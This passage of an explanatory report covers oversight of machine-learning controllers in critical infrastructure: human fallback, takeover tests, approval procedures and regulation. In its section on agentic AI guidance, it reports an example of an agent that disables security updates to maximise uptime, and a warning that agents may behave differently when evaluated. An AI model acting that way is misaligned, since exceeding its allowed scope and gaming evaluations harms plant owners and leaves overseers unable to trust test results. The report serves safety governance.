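Nuclear regulators have faced this problem since plants began to replace analogue protection with software. A reactor protection system often has four redundant channels. If all four run the same program, the system is protected against a broken circuit board in one channel, but an input that triggers a software error in one will trigger it in all of them.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its basic policy on common-cause failures in digital protection systems in 1993. An applicant must analyse each accident in the plant's safety report on the assumption that such a failure has disabled the protection system. If the failure could defeat a safety function, the plant needs a diverse backup that the same cause is unlikely to disable. The backup can perform the same function or a different one that gives adequate protection. Because the Commission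 considered such failures improbable, it allowed realistic rather than worst-case calculations, and the backup may be good-quality equipment that does not meet the full safety standard. Operators also need displays and manual controls that do not depend on the failed computers.

In 2023 the Commission began allowing applicants to use risk analysis to justify measures other than a diverse backup, if they can show that the remaining risk is acceptable. This option would be hard to use for a learned safety function, because the applicant would need a credible estimate of how often the function fails.

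Britain's Sizewell B reactor has a software-based primary protection system and a secondary one built from magnetic logic, without software. As Littlewood, Popov and Strigini describe, the designers aimed for the primary system to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. A later study found that one failure in 1,000 would still be tolerable, and the regulator accepted that figure. The owner had to pay for two protection systems, but the safety case did not depend on proving the software nearly perfect.

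### The case for uniform systems

Uniform systems have advantages. A supplier can put its whole testing budget into one model, operators learn one set of habits, and one correction repairs every site. The Blue Cut investigation partly supports this. Tests traced the bad frequency reading to one inverter model, and its maker agreed to add a five-second delay. Getting the mixed fleet to stay on at low voltage was much harder. One manufacturer said that 40% of its installed inverters would need major changes or replacement, and some other inverters came from companies that no longer existed.

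Suppose a fixed budget can reduce one model's failures to 1 in 1,000 disturbances, or reduce three models' failures to 1 in 300 each. The single model would control the entire battery fleet, while the three models would each control a third of its capacity. Assume β = 0.1 for the three models.

| | One model | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per disturbance | 3 MW | 10 MW |
| Loss of about 1,000 MW | Never | About 1 disturbance in 100 |
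| Loss of 3,000 MW | 1 disturbance in 1,000 | About 1 disturbance in 3,000 |

The mixed fleet fails more often and loses more on average, but it loses everything only a third as often. A grid operator should prefer it, because the reserve comfortably covers a loss of 1,000 MW, while a loss of 3,000 MW would leave nothing for any other fault. The owner of ten water works that supply separate towns should instead choose the better-tested single model and give each works a simple local fallback, because ten failures on one day do roughly ten times as much harm as one, apart from the strain on repair crews.

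The grid operator's choice also depends on β. If β is 0.3, the three models would fail together in 1 disturbance in 1,000, no better than the single model, and the fleet would still have the extra failures. The 27 student programs had a β of about 0.02, but the results for language models suggest that learned systems could have a much higher β. Before paying for a second model, an owner can replay the same disturbances through both and count how often the second fails when the first does.

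## Human operators as supervisors and as the fallback

Plans for a learned controller often rely on an operator, as the last resort, to watch it and take over if it fails. This is attractive because the operator is already on shift and unlikely to share the software's faults. But a human fallback, like any other, has to work when needed, so the owner needs evidence that the operator will notice the failure, know what to do and have time to do it.

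### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied process operators, gave the classic reasons for doubt. Her argument begins with designers who regard operators as unreliable and automate every task they can. The operators keep the tasks the designers could not automate and gain two new duties, watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

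Vigilance experiments published in 1950 found that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm system therefore has to do most of the monitoring, and somebody has to notice if it fails. Operators also cannot check each decision as it happens, because the owner installed the computer to decide faster and weigh more factors than they can. Bainbridge concluded that they can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable. If operators have to check the details, the computer must work by methods and at a speed they can follow, which few neural networks do.

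A controller that works well can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a cooling pipe slowly clogs, the controller opens the valve a little further each day, which keeps the temperature on target. Once the valve is fully open, the temperature suddenly climbs.

Taking over requires skills that the automation has stopped the operator from practising. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it oscillate. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether the fault or their own clumsy corrections are causing the oscillation. Operators also lose their knowledge of the plant, which people acquire mainly by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had once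 run them by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience.

An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time, and is therefore both out of practice and short of information when the job demands more skill than usual.

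Better automation gives operators less practice at taking over. Suppose operators have to take over from a controller four times a year, and five crews share the shifts. Each crew takes over about once every 15 months. If an improved controller requires a takeover only once every two years, each crew takes over about once every ten years. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

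The argument is weaker where operators get practice in other ways. Someone who corrects a machine-learning model's demand forecast most mornings can still forecast demand when the model fails. The argument also matters less where shutting down is simple and cheap, because the shutdown can be automatic, as Bainbridge recommended. It applies most strongly to functions that have to keep running, such as controlling grid voltage.

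Training can remove the judgment that makes people useful as a fallback. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the point to procedures and design. Engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of their solutions would work if people did not adapt.

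### Whether there is time

A person can serve as the fallback only if

t(notice) + t(diagnose) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(harm).

All times count from the start of the fault, and t(act) includes the time the equipment takes to respond. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) use a similar idea, the Last Time To Decide, in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*. The Last Time To Decide is the deadline minus the action's lead time, so each possible action has its own.

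A human operator can usually serve as the fallback for a slow process. In a hypothetical case, a machine-learning pump controller stops filling a reservoir that holds five hours' supply. An alarm sounds after 10 minutes. The operator takes an hour to find the cause, 20 minutes to choose a remedy and 30 minutes to start the pumps by hand. Pumping resumes two hours after the failure, and even an operator who took twice as long would restart it before the reservoir emptied. Without the alarm, though, an operator who checks the level once per eight-hour shift might find the reservoir already empty.

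Grid operators may have only minutes to respond to an overload. An overloaded line heats up and expands, and automatic protection eventually disconnects it. Suppose this happens after 15 minutes, and that changing the output of generators takes 6 minutes to relieve the line, so the operator must decide by minute 9. If operators take 8 minutes on average to notice, diagnose and decide, and their times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, 31% of responses will be too late. Switching lines at a substation might take effect within a minute. Operators could then decide as late as minute 14, and only about one response in 740 would be too late. If a learned system has been managing the line and the operator first needs 15 minutes to understand the state of the grid, neither action will come in time.

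The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is an officially documented case of a process that leaves people only seconds to respond. An expert panel attributed it to many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control. AI was not one of them. Voltage rose during this blackout, whereas it falls in the voltage collapses discussed earlier, but both can leave people very little time.

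Operators coped well with the slower problems that came first. Between 12:03 and 12:08, and again between 12:19 and 12:22, power swung back and forth across the grid. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), Spanish and French operators damped the swings by reducing cross-border exports and reconnecting lines. These measures also raised the voltage, but it stayed within the operating range. The description of the final sequence combines that article's account with the times in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

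| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points on the Spanish grid |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces start to trip, 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
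| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to neighbouring countries have disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops |

Many of these generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each trip raised it further and set off more trips. The loss of synchronism came only 22 seconds after the Granada trip and 79 seconds after the voltage began to rise.

Connecting more shunt reactors could have lowered the voltage. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was in use. Operators had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier, when the power swings pulled the voltage down, and there wasn't enough time to reconnect it by hand.

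Even noticing the danger would have been difficult. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that the voltage on the 400-kilovolt side of the Granada transformer was 417.9 kilovolts when it tripped. Spain's upper limit was 435 kilovolts, so an operator waiting for a reading above the limit would have had no reason to act before this first trip. The last reading near Badajoz before the second trip was 434.0 kilovolts, still just inside the limit.

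The panel recommended switching shunt reactors automatically and having generators respond to voltage wherever possible. Conventional control can do both. The panel's simulations also showed that larger reserves of voltage control could have prevented the cascade, and people can plan such reserves hours ahead. A learned voltage controller that might fail in a cascade like this needs an automatic fallback. Bainbridge likewise argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

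People can still influence a fast process by choosing its priorities in advance. Dehghani, Khan and Nazaripouya (2026), in *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of Inverter-Based Resources Under Actuator Degradation*, let an operator set one number, μ, while a fast controller adjusts an inverter. When the controller wants more output than a soft limit s, the inverter receives

u = (w + μs) / (1 + μ),

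where w is the output the controller wants. Suppose the inverter's physical limit is 100 and its soft limit is 80. If the controller asks for 120, the inverter delivers 100 with μ = 1 and 90 with μ = 3. The higher setting leaves something in reserve for the next disturbance, at the price of less accurate voltage. Dehghani and colleagues tested the method by simulating an inverter, which leaves open how well a busy operator would choose μ.

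### Experiments on reliance and skill

Psychologists have tested parts of Bainbridge's argument since the 1980s. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it took over later stages of a job, such as choosing an action, or did more of the work within a stage. The measure was Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if a result tends to rise with the degree of automation.

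| Result | Average τ |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation fails | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what the system is doing | −0.29 |
| Workload | −0.24 |

More automation improved routine work and made failures harder to handle. It also reduced workload, but this was the only effect that was not statistically significant. The harm seemed most likely once the automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. A display of how close a grid is to collapse would therefore be safer than a recommendation to switch a particular line, because the recommendation selects an action.

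The τ values measure how consistently results moved in one direction, but not by how much, so an owner cannot convert −0.34 into minutes of delay. Only about half of the experiments measured manual performance after a failure. Few involved professional operators in realistic settings, a weakness the researchers later acknowledged.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, gave the prediction a harder test, with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator, and did not find the trade-off. The result fits an argument they made in an earlier exchange, that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from simple laboratory tasks may not carry over to a control room.

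Several of the researchers behind the meta-analysis disagreed. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected to the simulator study's type of automation and its lack of a measure of routine performance, and suspected that it had too few participants to detect an effect. The "lumberjack effect" is their name for the trade-off, because taller trees fall harder. The dispute leaves owners without a reliable general estimate for professional crews, so the practical response is to measure their own.

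Medicine provides clearer figures on AI advice. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right in 82% of cases when the suggestion was correct, but in only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

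Similar behaviour in a control room would make the operator a much weaker check on the model. In the earlier example, the model identified the damaged steam generator correctly in 98 of 100 ruptures, and an operator working alone did so in 95. If the operator caught 95% of the model's errors, only 0.1 wrong identifications per 100 ruptures would remain. If the operator caught 46%, as the experienced radiologists did, about 1.1 would remain. Plant operators may do better or worse than radiologists, but an owner should not multiply the two error rates as if they were independent.

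A computer's advice can also do harm when operators don't rely on it. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer help made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

Evidence also suggests that skills fade. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan instruments and fly by hand mostly well, even if they rarely practised these skills. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. These results support Bainbridge's point about knowledge more than her point about hand control, and suggest that diagnosis is the skill most in need of monitoring.

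Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help find growths. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall.

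In a randomised experiment at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The task was short and unrelated to running a plant, but the result is relevant to Bainbridge's concern about the next generation. Veterans may handle a takeover well while recent hires, who have always had the learned system, do not.

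### Adaptive allocation

One possible remedy is adaptive allocation, which moves tasks between operator and machine while the plant is running. Operators do more of the work when they have time for it, which keeps them in practice, and the machine takes over some of their tasks when they are busy. *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation* (Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes, 2020), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines the approach as a real-time change in the degree of automation, triggered by conditions such as poor performance or high workload.

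Bainbridge describes an early system, built by Chu and Rouse in 1979, in which a computer took over decisions from a busy operator. The computer took over when an operator who was controlling manually had one other task waiting. With an autopilot in control, the operator had more attention to spare, so the computer waited until three tasks had built up.

Queued tasks are easy to count, but their number doesn't indicate how difficult each one is. A trigger based on performance, such as pressure drifting from its set-point, responds only after control has started to worsen. Plant events, such as a turbine trip, can provide an earlier trigger, but they don't indicate whether the crew is coping. Designers can also estimate workload from heart rate or eye movements, though these vary between people and for reasons unrelated to work.

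The thresholds for taking over and handing back also need to be far enough apart. If the machine takes over at three waiting tasks and hands back at two, control may switch every few minutes. Handing back only when the queue is empty would reduce this. The operator would still have to learn what happened while the machine was in control, so adaptive allocation can create the same sudden takeovers it is supposed to prevent.

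Operators may not cooperate with adaptive allocation either. In a 1972 study that Bainbridge quotes, they let the computer assign most tasks when loads were light, and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Adaptive allocation relies on the opposite behavior. Operators also have to know at every moment which tasks the computer has taken, or a task may be left undone.

The evidence on performance is encouraging but limited. Higgins and colleagues report that a companion review found that adaptive automation improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. A small amount of research suggested that it also helped them recognise and recover from failures.

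Higgins and colleagues then checked whether the Commission's guidance would let its staff review such a system. The guidance was sufficient for some matters, such as how operators monitor the automation and detect its failures, but not for deciding which functions should be adaptive, which task arrangements the system may switch between, or what should trigger a switch. If a nuclear company proposed to hand feedwater control to a machine whenever three alarms were waiting, a reviewer would have few criteria for judging whether three was the right number. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* still listed these gaps in December 2025, along with the operator's changing role.

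### The objection to human approval

Some critics think that requiring a person to approve a machine's actions can do more harm than good. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described operators of automated systems as a "moral crumple zone". They absorb the blame for an accident, even when they had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight, and that requiring it can make a faulty system look acceptable.

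Simple arithmetic supports part of the objection. Suppose a learned system proposes a set-point change every four minutes, or 120 in an eight-hour shift. If a proper check takes five minutes, checking them all would take ten hours. An operator who did nothing else all shift would still have to approve at least 24 without a proper check, and the log would record a human decision for all 120.

Human approval can work if the approver has authority, time and practice. Authority means being able to reject an action or switch the system off without asking a manager. It is worth little if the company reprimands operators for unnecessary stops, because they will then wait until they are certain. To give the operator time, the owner can let a conventional check pass small changes and send only those with serious consequences to a person. At five minutes each, six proposals a shift would take half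 an hour to check. Practice means regularly working out an answer without the system's help, so that the operator has something to compare its proposal with.

Operators may want to practice manual control more than managers expect. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She linked this to the way skill gives people status and confidence that they can take over.

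Both sides could be right about different plants, since the critics describe approval as organisations often arrange it and the reply describes how they could arrange it. None of the experiments above varied authority, time and practice together, so an owner who relies on approval for safety has to test it on site. If approvers catch few errors, the owner should stop counting them as a layer of protection and not hold them responsible for errors they had no real chance of catching.

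### Tests to run before counting on a person

Timed takeovers in a simulator provide the most direct evidence of whether operators can serve as the fallback. The learned system fails without warning while the crew is busy with something else, in some runs near the end of a night shift. Timing starts at the fault rather than the alarm, so that it includes the period before anyone could notice. Recording separately how long the crew takes to notice, diagnose, decide and act shows what to improve. A crew that diagnoses slowly may need better displays, while one that decides slowly may be unsure of its authority.

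The number of tests depends on the success rate the owner wants to claim. To show with 95% confidence that at least nine takeovers in ten succeed, crews need 29 successes in a row, or 45 out of 46 if the plan allows for one failure. Even 29 straight successes reach only the weak end of SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. Ten crews could provide 30 tests by facing three faults each. The three faults should be different, because repeating one with the same crew mostly tests whether they remember the exercise.

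Regular manual control maintains operators' skills and lets the plant's owner measure them. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise in a simulator if that is impractical. If a learned controller saves $240 a day, half an hour of manual control in each of three shifts loses about $15 of that saving. The automatic safeguards stay on during these periods. The owner can compare how far the process strays from its set-point under manual control with the figures from a year earlier. A steady rise suggests that skills are fading.

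Operators need simulated faults to practise diagnosis, the skill that caused the airline pilots more trouble, because running the system manually on ordinary days gives them little practice at it. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than specific responses.

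Testing operators with wrong advice shows whether requiring their approval adds any safety. Trainers mix a few bad proposals into a simulated shift, then count how many the operators reject and how many good ones they reject by mistake. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer whose failure rate was artificially raised to keep them alert, so the test belongs in the simulator.

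Crews should also practise without the learned system's displays, since whatever disables the system may also disable them. On a grid, the exercise has to include other companies. Power Magazine reports that the Iberian panel recommended that grid operators and power producers hold regular joint drills to test response times.

The owner should repeat all these tests every year or so and include the newest operators, because testing only people who once ran the plant by hand will overstate how well the crew can take over. If crews are too slow, an earlier alarm or a faster valve may give them enough time. Otherwise the fallback has to be an automatic shutdown or a conventional controller.

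## Who decides, and under what rules

The results of such tests go to the people who approve or refuse a handover, and in most plants several of them have to agree. In the earlier chemical plant example, the proposed learned controller would save $400,000 a year by running the plant closer to a pressure limit, but would raise the demands on the pressure trip from 0.1 to 0.5 a year. Suppose the plant is in the United States and the company allows this unit at most 0.001 accidents a year.

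### From proposal to withdrawal

An engineer in the plant's control group writes the proposal. It should name a single function, such as choosing the pressure set-point within a stated range, and describe the best conventional alternative, the fallback, and how often the trip is expected to be needed. The head of the unit can reject the proposal if a retuned conventional controller would achieve most of the saving. Rejecting it at this stage costs the least because nobody has yet paid for a validated simulator.

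The proposal then enters change control. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, requires plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals to have a written procedure for this, called management of change. Before making a change, the company must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and operating procedures, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. It must also train the affected operators before start-up. A typical review group includes operations, maintenance and safety staff, and any of them can block the controller if, for example, nobody has written a procedure for running the unit without it.

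OSHA exempts a "replacement in kind", which meets the original design specification, from its management-of-change requirements. A retrained model can easily be mistaken for one because the software, screens and connections look the same, but its response to any input may have changed. The plant's procedure should therefore state that retraining counts as a change.

Next, a safety assessor who did not work on the project checks the accident figures. With the existing trip, the controller would cause 0.0025 accidents a year, which exceeds the limit, so the assessor should refuse the controller. The team then proposes the better trip, which should fail on one demand in 1,000 and would meet the limit. The assessor can still refuse if the team cannot support that failure rate, or if the estimate of 0.5 demands a year comes from a simulator that nobody has compared with the plant. The head of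 the unit must also review the business case again, because the better trip costs another $1 million.

OSHA does not approve the controller in advance, but its inspectors can penalise the company later if the records show that it skipped a step. British regulators have more power. The operator of a high-hazard site must review its safety report before making a change that could significantly affect the risk of a major accident, and the authorities can prohibit operation if the safeguards are seriously deficient. A nuclear plant may need its regulator's permission before it can start.

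The plant can then begin a trial. CISA and its partner agencies recommend starting on equipment built for testing, then moving to realistic systems outside production, including real hardware, and only then to the live plant. After that, the trial could proceed like this:

| Stage | What the controller may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running, 3 months | Calculate set-points that nobody uses | Engineers can explain its largest differences from the existing controller |
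| Advice, 3 months | Suggest set-points to operators | Operators reject bad suggestions that trainers plant in simulator exercises |
| Limited control, 6 months | Change the set-point on day shifts, within half the approved range | Pressure alarms are no more frequent than forecast, and practice takeovers succeed |
| Full control | Use the whole approved range at any time | Review after one year |

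The head of operations decides whether to move to the next stage, and anyone on shift should be able to switch the controller off without asking.

A one-year trial is too short to measure a rate of 0.5 demands a year, so the plant needs an earlier sign of trouble. Suppose the pressure is forecast to pass a warning level, set below the trip point, an average of six times a quarter. The approval could require a return to conventional control after 12 warnings in one quarter. If warnings occur at random, a controller that performs as forecast would reach that threshold in about 2% of quarters. One that causes twice as many warnings would reach it in about 54% of quarters and would have about a 79% chance of reaching it at least once in two quarters.

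A promise to withdraw the system is hard to keep, because by the third year the plant may have stopped maintaining the old controller and the crew may have stopped practising. The review should therefore include switching back to the fallback for a day or two. If the operations manager refuses because the switch seems too risky, the plant no longer has a working fallback and the approval should lapse.

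### What the security agencies advise

The December 2025 guidance by nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, is the most detailed official advice on these decisions. The agencies first tell owners to consider whether an established capability would meet the need before trying something newer and more complex. They also advise owners to compare the options on security, performance, complexity, cost and effect on safety, and to check whether they have the staff to maintain an AI system. This advice is close to the earlier test, L − max(H, C) > A.

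The agencies illustrate this with a fictional company that is considering AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company wants to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, requires false alarms to be rare, and limits the load on its network. The example is weaker than the advice because it never compares the AI with an established method, such as vibration thresholds. The only stated risk of a wrong prediction is replacing equipment too early, although a missed failure would probably cost more. An owner who copies the example should add the comparison and the risk of missed failures.

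The agencies recommend limiting active closed-loop control by AI without a human in the loop, because of concerns about safety and delays. If AI changes the control logic, they recommend that owners add points at which a person intervenes, triggered by a safety threshold, a different sensor or a change in the plant's state. The word "limit" allows exceptions for functions that are too fast for anyone to approve. However, the agencies do not say how owners should identify these functions, and human approval also has limits.

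Owners should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems when the AI's performance or safety falls too low. The fallback can be conventional automation or manual control, and the plant's emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies give no numbers for these thresholds, which is reasonable for guidance covering both dams and chemical plants, but an owner could set a threshold so loose that it never triggers a return to the fallback.

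The strictest advice concerns language models, which the agencies say "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions in operational technology, noting that they can produce plausible but false information. This is a judgement about reliability, so it could change as the models improve. The agencies also do not define a safety decision, which leaves some cases unclear. If a language model names the ruptured steam generator and an operator confirms it within seconds, the model may in effect have made the decision, even though it was formally the operator's.

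The guidance is voluntary, but after an accident a court or an insurer could use it to judge what a careful owner would have done. BP and several security companies, including Cisco and Darktrace, contributed to it, so at least some of industry accepts this kind of advice.

### Later guidance on AI agents

On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced further joint guidance, on AI agents that plan and act through other software. Six agencies from five countries wrote it, led by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC). The German and Dutch agencies that had joined the earlier guidance did not take part. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) mainly covers office and business computing, and refers readers to the December guidance for governing AI in plant systems.

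The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to critical systems. An agent should start with little authority and gain more in steps, and the owner should be ready to take authority back after a failure. The agent should not be able to change its own permissions, and any authority it passes to another agent should expire at a set time. An agent that is uncertain should stop and refer the matter to a person.

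In one of the agencies' examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require restarts. In a plant, an agent told to reduce nuisance alarms might raise the alarm thresholds. The agents' permissions could allow these changes, so the owner has to forbid them explicitly as well as state the goal.

ASD's ACSC and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. This weakens the evidence from a staged trial, because an agent that behaves well while giving advice may not do so once it has full control. The agencies suggest varying the timing and conditions of tests, which helps if the agent cannot tell a test from normal operation.

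For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest that several agents approve the action, and for high stakes they add a human. Plants have reason to be cautious about relying on approval by several agents, since language models often make the same mistakes as one another. The suggestion for high-stakes actions conflicts with the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but they probably expect some owners to go further than that advice.

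### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main rules for infrastructure do not apply yet. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to be a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. Chemical plants are not on this list, but the Act may still cover AI in their equipment through EU product rules, such as those for pressure equipment.

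The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component in July. There are now two ways to qualify:

- The component's intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- Its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose.

Systems used only for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience, do not count unless their failure would endanger health and safety. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, an article by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that this exception can include systems that seem to have nothing to do with safety.

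A learned trip qualifies because of its purpose, as does an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, an example given in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*. A pump controller that saves electricity is harder to classify. It is outside the definition if its worst failure is a higher bill, but may be inside if it could let the pressure fall so far that dirty groundwater enters the pipes. The definition leaves open whether to judge the failure with the plant's other safeguards working. The same controller might endanger nobody if the plant has a reliable low-pressure cut-in, so a supplier would prefer to count that safeguard, though a cautious regulator might not.

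The requirements for infrastructure systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The date for AI in products that already need safety certification is now 2 August 2028. Machinery has moved to a separate regulation, and the European Commission must add AI requirements to it by the same date.

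Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the European Union, a model counts as on the market once its first unit has gone on sale. A supplier that lawfully sells one learned controller in November 2027 can therefore sell the unchanged design to a hundred water companies in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that systems used by public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. That deadline may apply to a municipal water works but not to a private one.

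If retraining counts as a significant design change, the exemption also gives suppliers a reason to tolerate drift in old models, since retraining them would require certification. If it does not count, a model could change completely over several years and stay exempt. Neither result is good for a plant, so owners should put their own retraining and testing requirements in the contract.

Once the rules apply, the supplier has to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. For infrastructure systems, the supplier normally certifies its own compliance. National authorities can investigate later and order the supplier to withdraw the system. An unsafe system may therefore already be running when someone outside the plant first has the chance to reject it.

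The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are meant to help suppliers decide whether their systems count as high-risk. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft came out in May, before the July regulation changed the definition, so suppliers should check its examples against the new text.

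### US nuclear rules

In the United States, a nuclear plant can make many changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission first. Its engineers check each change against eight criteria. The plant needs a licence amendment if, for example, the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, or could make important equipment fail in a way that has a result not already analysed. Commission inspectors can review the plant's reasoning later.

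A maintenance forecast that only informs staff would often pass this screening. A neural network that controls feedwater probably would not, because engineers would struggle to show that it cannot fail in a new way. The plant would then have to apply for an amendment, and the Commission's staff could refuse it for lack of evidence. The rules also allow only licensed operators to handle the reactor's controls. That rule is easy to apply to a model that gives advice, but how it would apply to an agent that works the same screens as a person is less clear.

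Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules for any type of reactor, requires an applicant to analyse the plant's functions and show how it assigns the safety functions to people, automation, active and passive equipment, and inherent characteristics. This could correct a problem from 1983, when Pulliam and colleagues noticed that companies rarely recorded why a function was assigned to a person. But Part 53 is optional for new licences and does not require existing plants to reconstruct their records.

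In October 2024, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. It found that they could generally accommodate AI, although some areas might need clarification or more guidance. Applicants can therefore use the existing approval process, but the review does not show that any particular learned system would be approved. The earlier review of adaptive automation, for example, found few criteria for judging when control should pass between a crew and a machine. The US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI in September 2024.

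The Commission's recent pages use "super intelligence", or SI, where older ones use AI. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 introduced the term and that it refers to the same technologies. An "SI-enabled" monitoring system may therefore be an ordinary model that detects worn bearings. The new name does not change what evidence a plant needs.

### Grid and state rules

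NERC's mandatory standards for North American grids affect machine-learning systems mainly by regulating the computers they run on and the people who use them. Utilities must record the configuration of important control computers, authorise changes to it and check that the changes do not weaken security. They also need a plan for security risks from suppliers. Only certified operators may do the main real-time jobs in a control room, and in its published work on AI, NERC treats the technology mostly as an aid to those operators.

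NERC defines an operating instruction as a command from operating personnel, and excludes discussions of possible options. A tool such as GridOptions, which presents several plans and leaves the command to a person, fits this rule more easily than software that sends set-points directly to generators. A utility could follow all the standards described here without knowing how often its model is wrong.

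State laws add little so far. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to have a reasonable risk-management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards institute NIST. They may write the policy after deploying the system. The act does not say which functions AI may perform, and its main purpose is to limit government restrictions on the private use of computers.

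| Rules | When a learned system is covered | Who can refuse it before it operates |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA change control | It changes a process with large quantities of dangerous chemicals | The company |
| EU AI Act | It is a safety component of listed infrastructure, from December 2027 | The supplier, which certifies itself |
| US nuclear rules | It changes a licensed plant | The company, and the regulator if the change fails the screening |
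| NERC standards | It runs on covered grid computers | The utility |
| Montana's 2025 act | It controls critical infrastructure | The company |

Only the nuclear rules regularly let an outsider refuse a specific system in advance. In the other cases, the owner's assessor is the last independent check, so the assessor should not report to the manager who would benefit from the saving.

### What plant-by-plant approval misses

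Change control depends on someone proposing a change, but a supplier can use a software update to add a machine-learning feature to equipment the plant already owns. The plant's engineers might see only a new version number and a note about "improved loop performance". CISA and its partners report that some operational technology devices now have built-in AI, which may need an internet connection.

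The agencies advise owners to use their contracts to demand details of any AI features, including where the models run and what data they use. The supplier should warn the owner if it finds signs that the AI could give bad advice or act wrongly. The owner should also be able to switch AI features off, and should ask whether the product can work without a constant connection to the supplier. The agencies also recommend a list of software components. This list shows that a product contains a model but not which functions the model performs, so the contract should require the supplier to state those too.

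A small water company may not have the bargaining power to get such terms. Several could buy together, or a regulator could require the disclosure from every supplier. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring the supplier of a high-risk system to have written agreements with the companies that provide its models and components. Since the July amendment, breaches can lead to fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The system's supplier gets information through these agreements, but the plant's owner still has to obtain it from the supplier.

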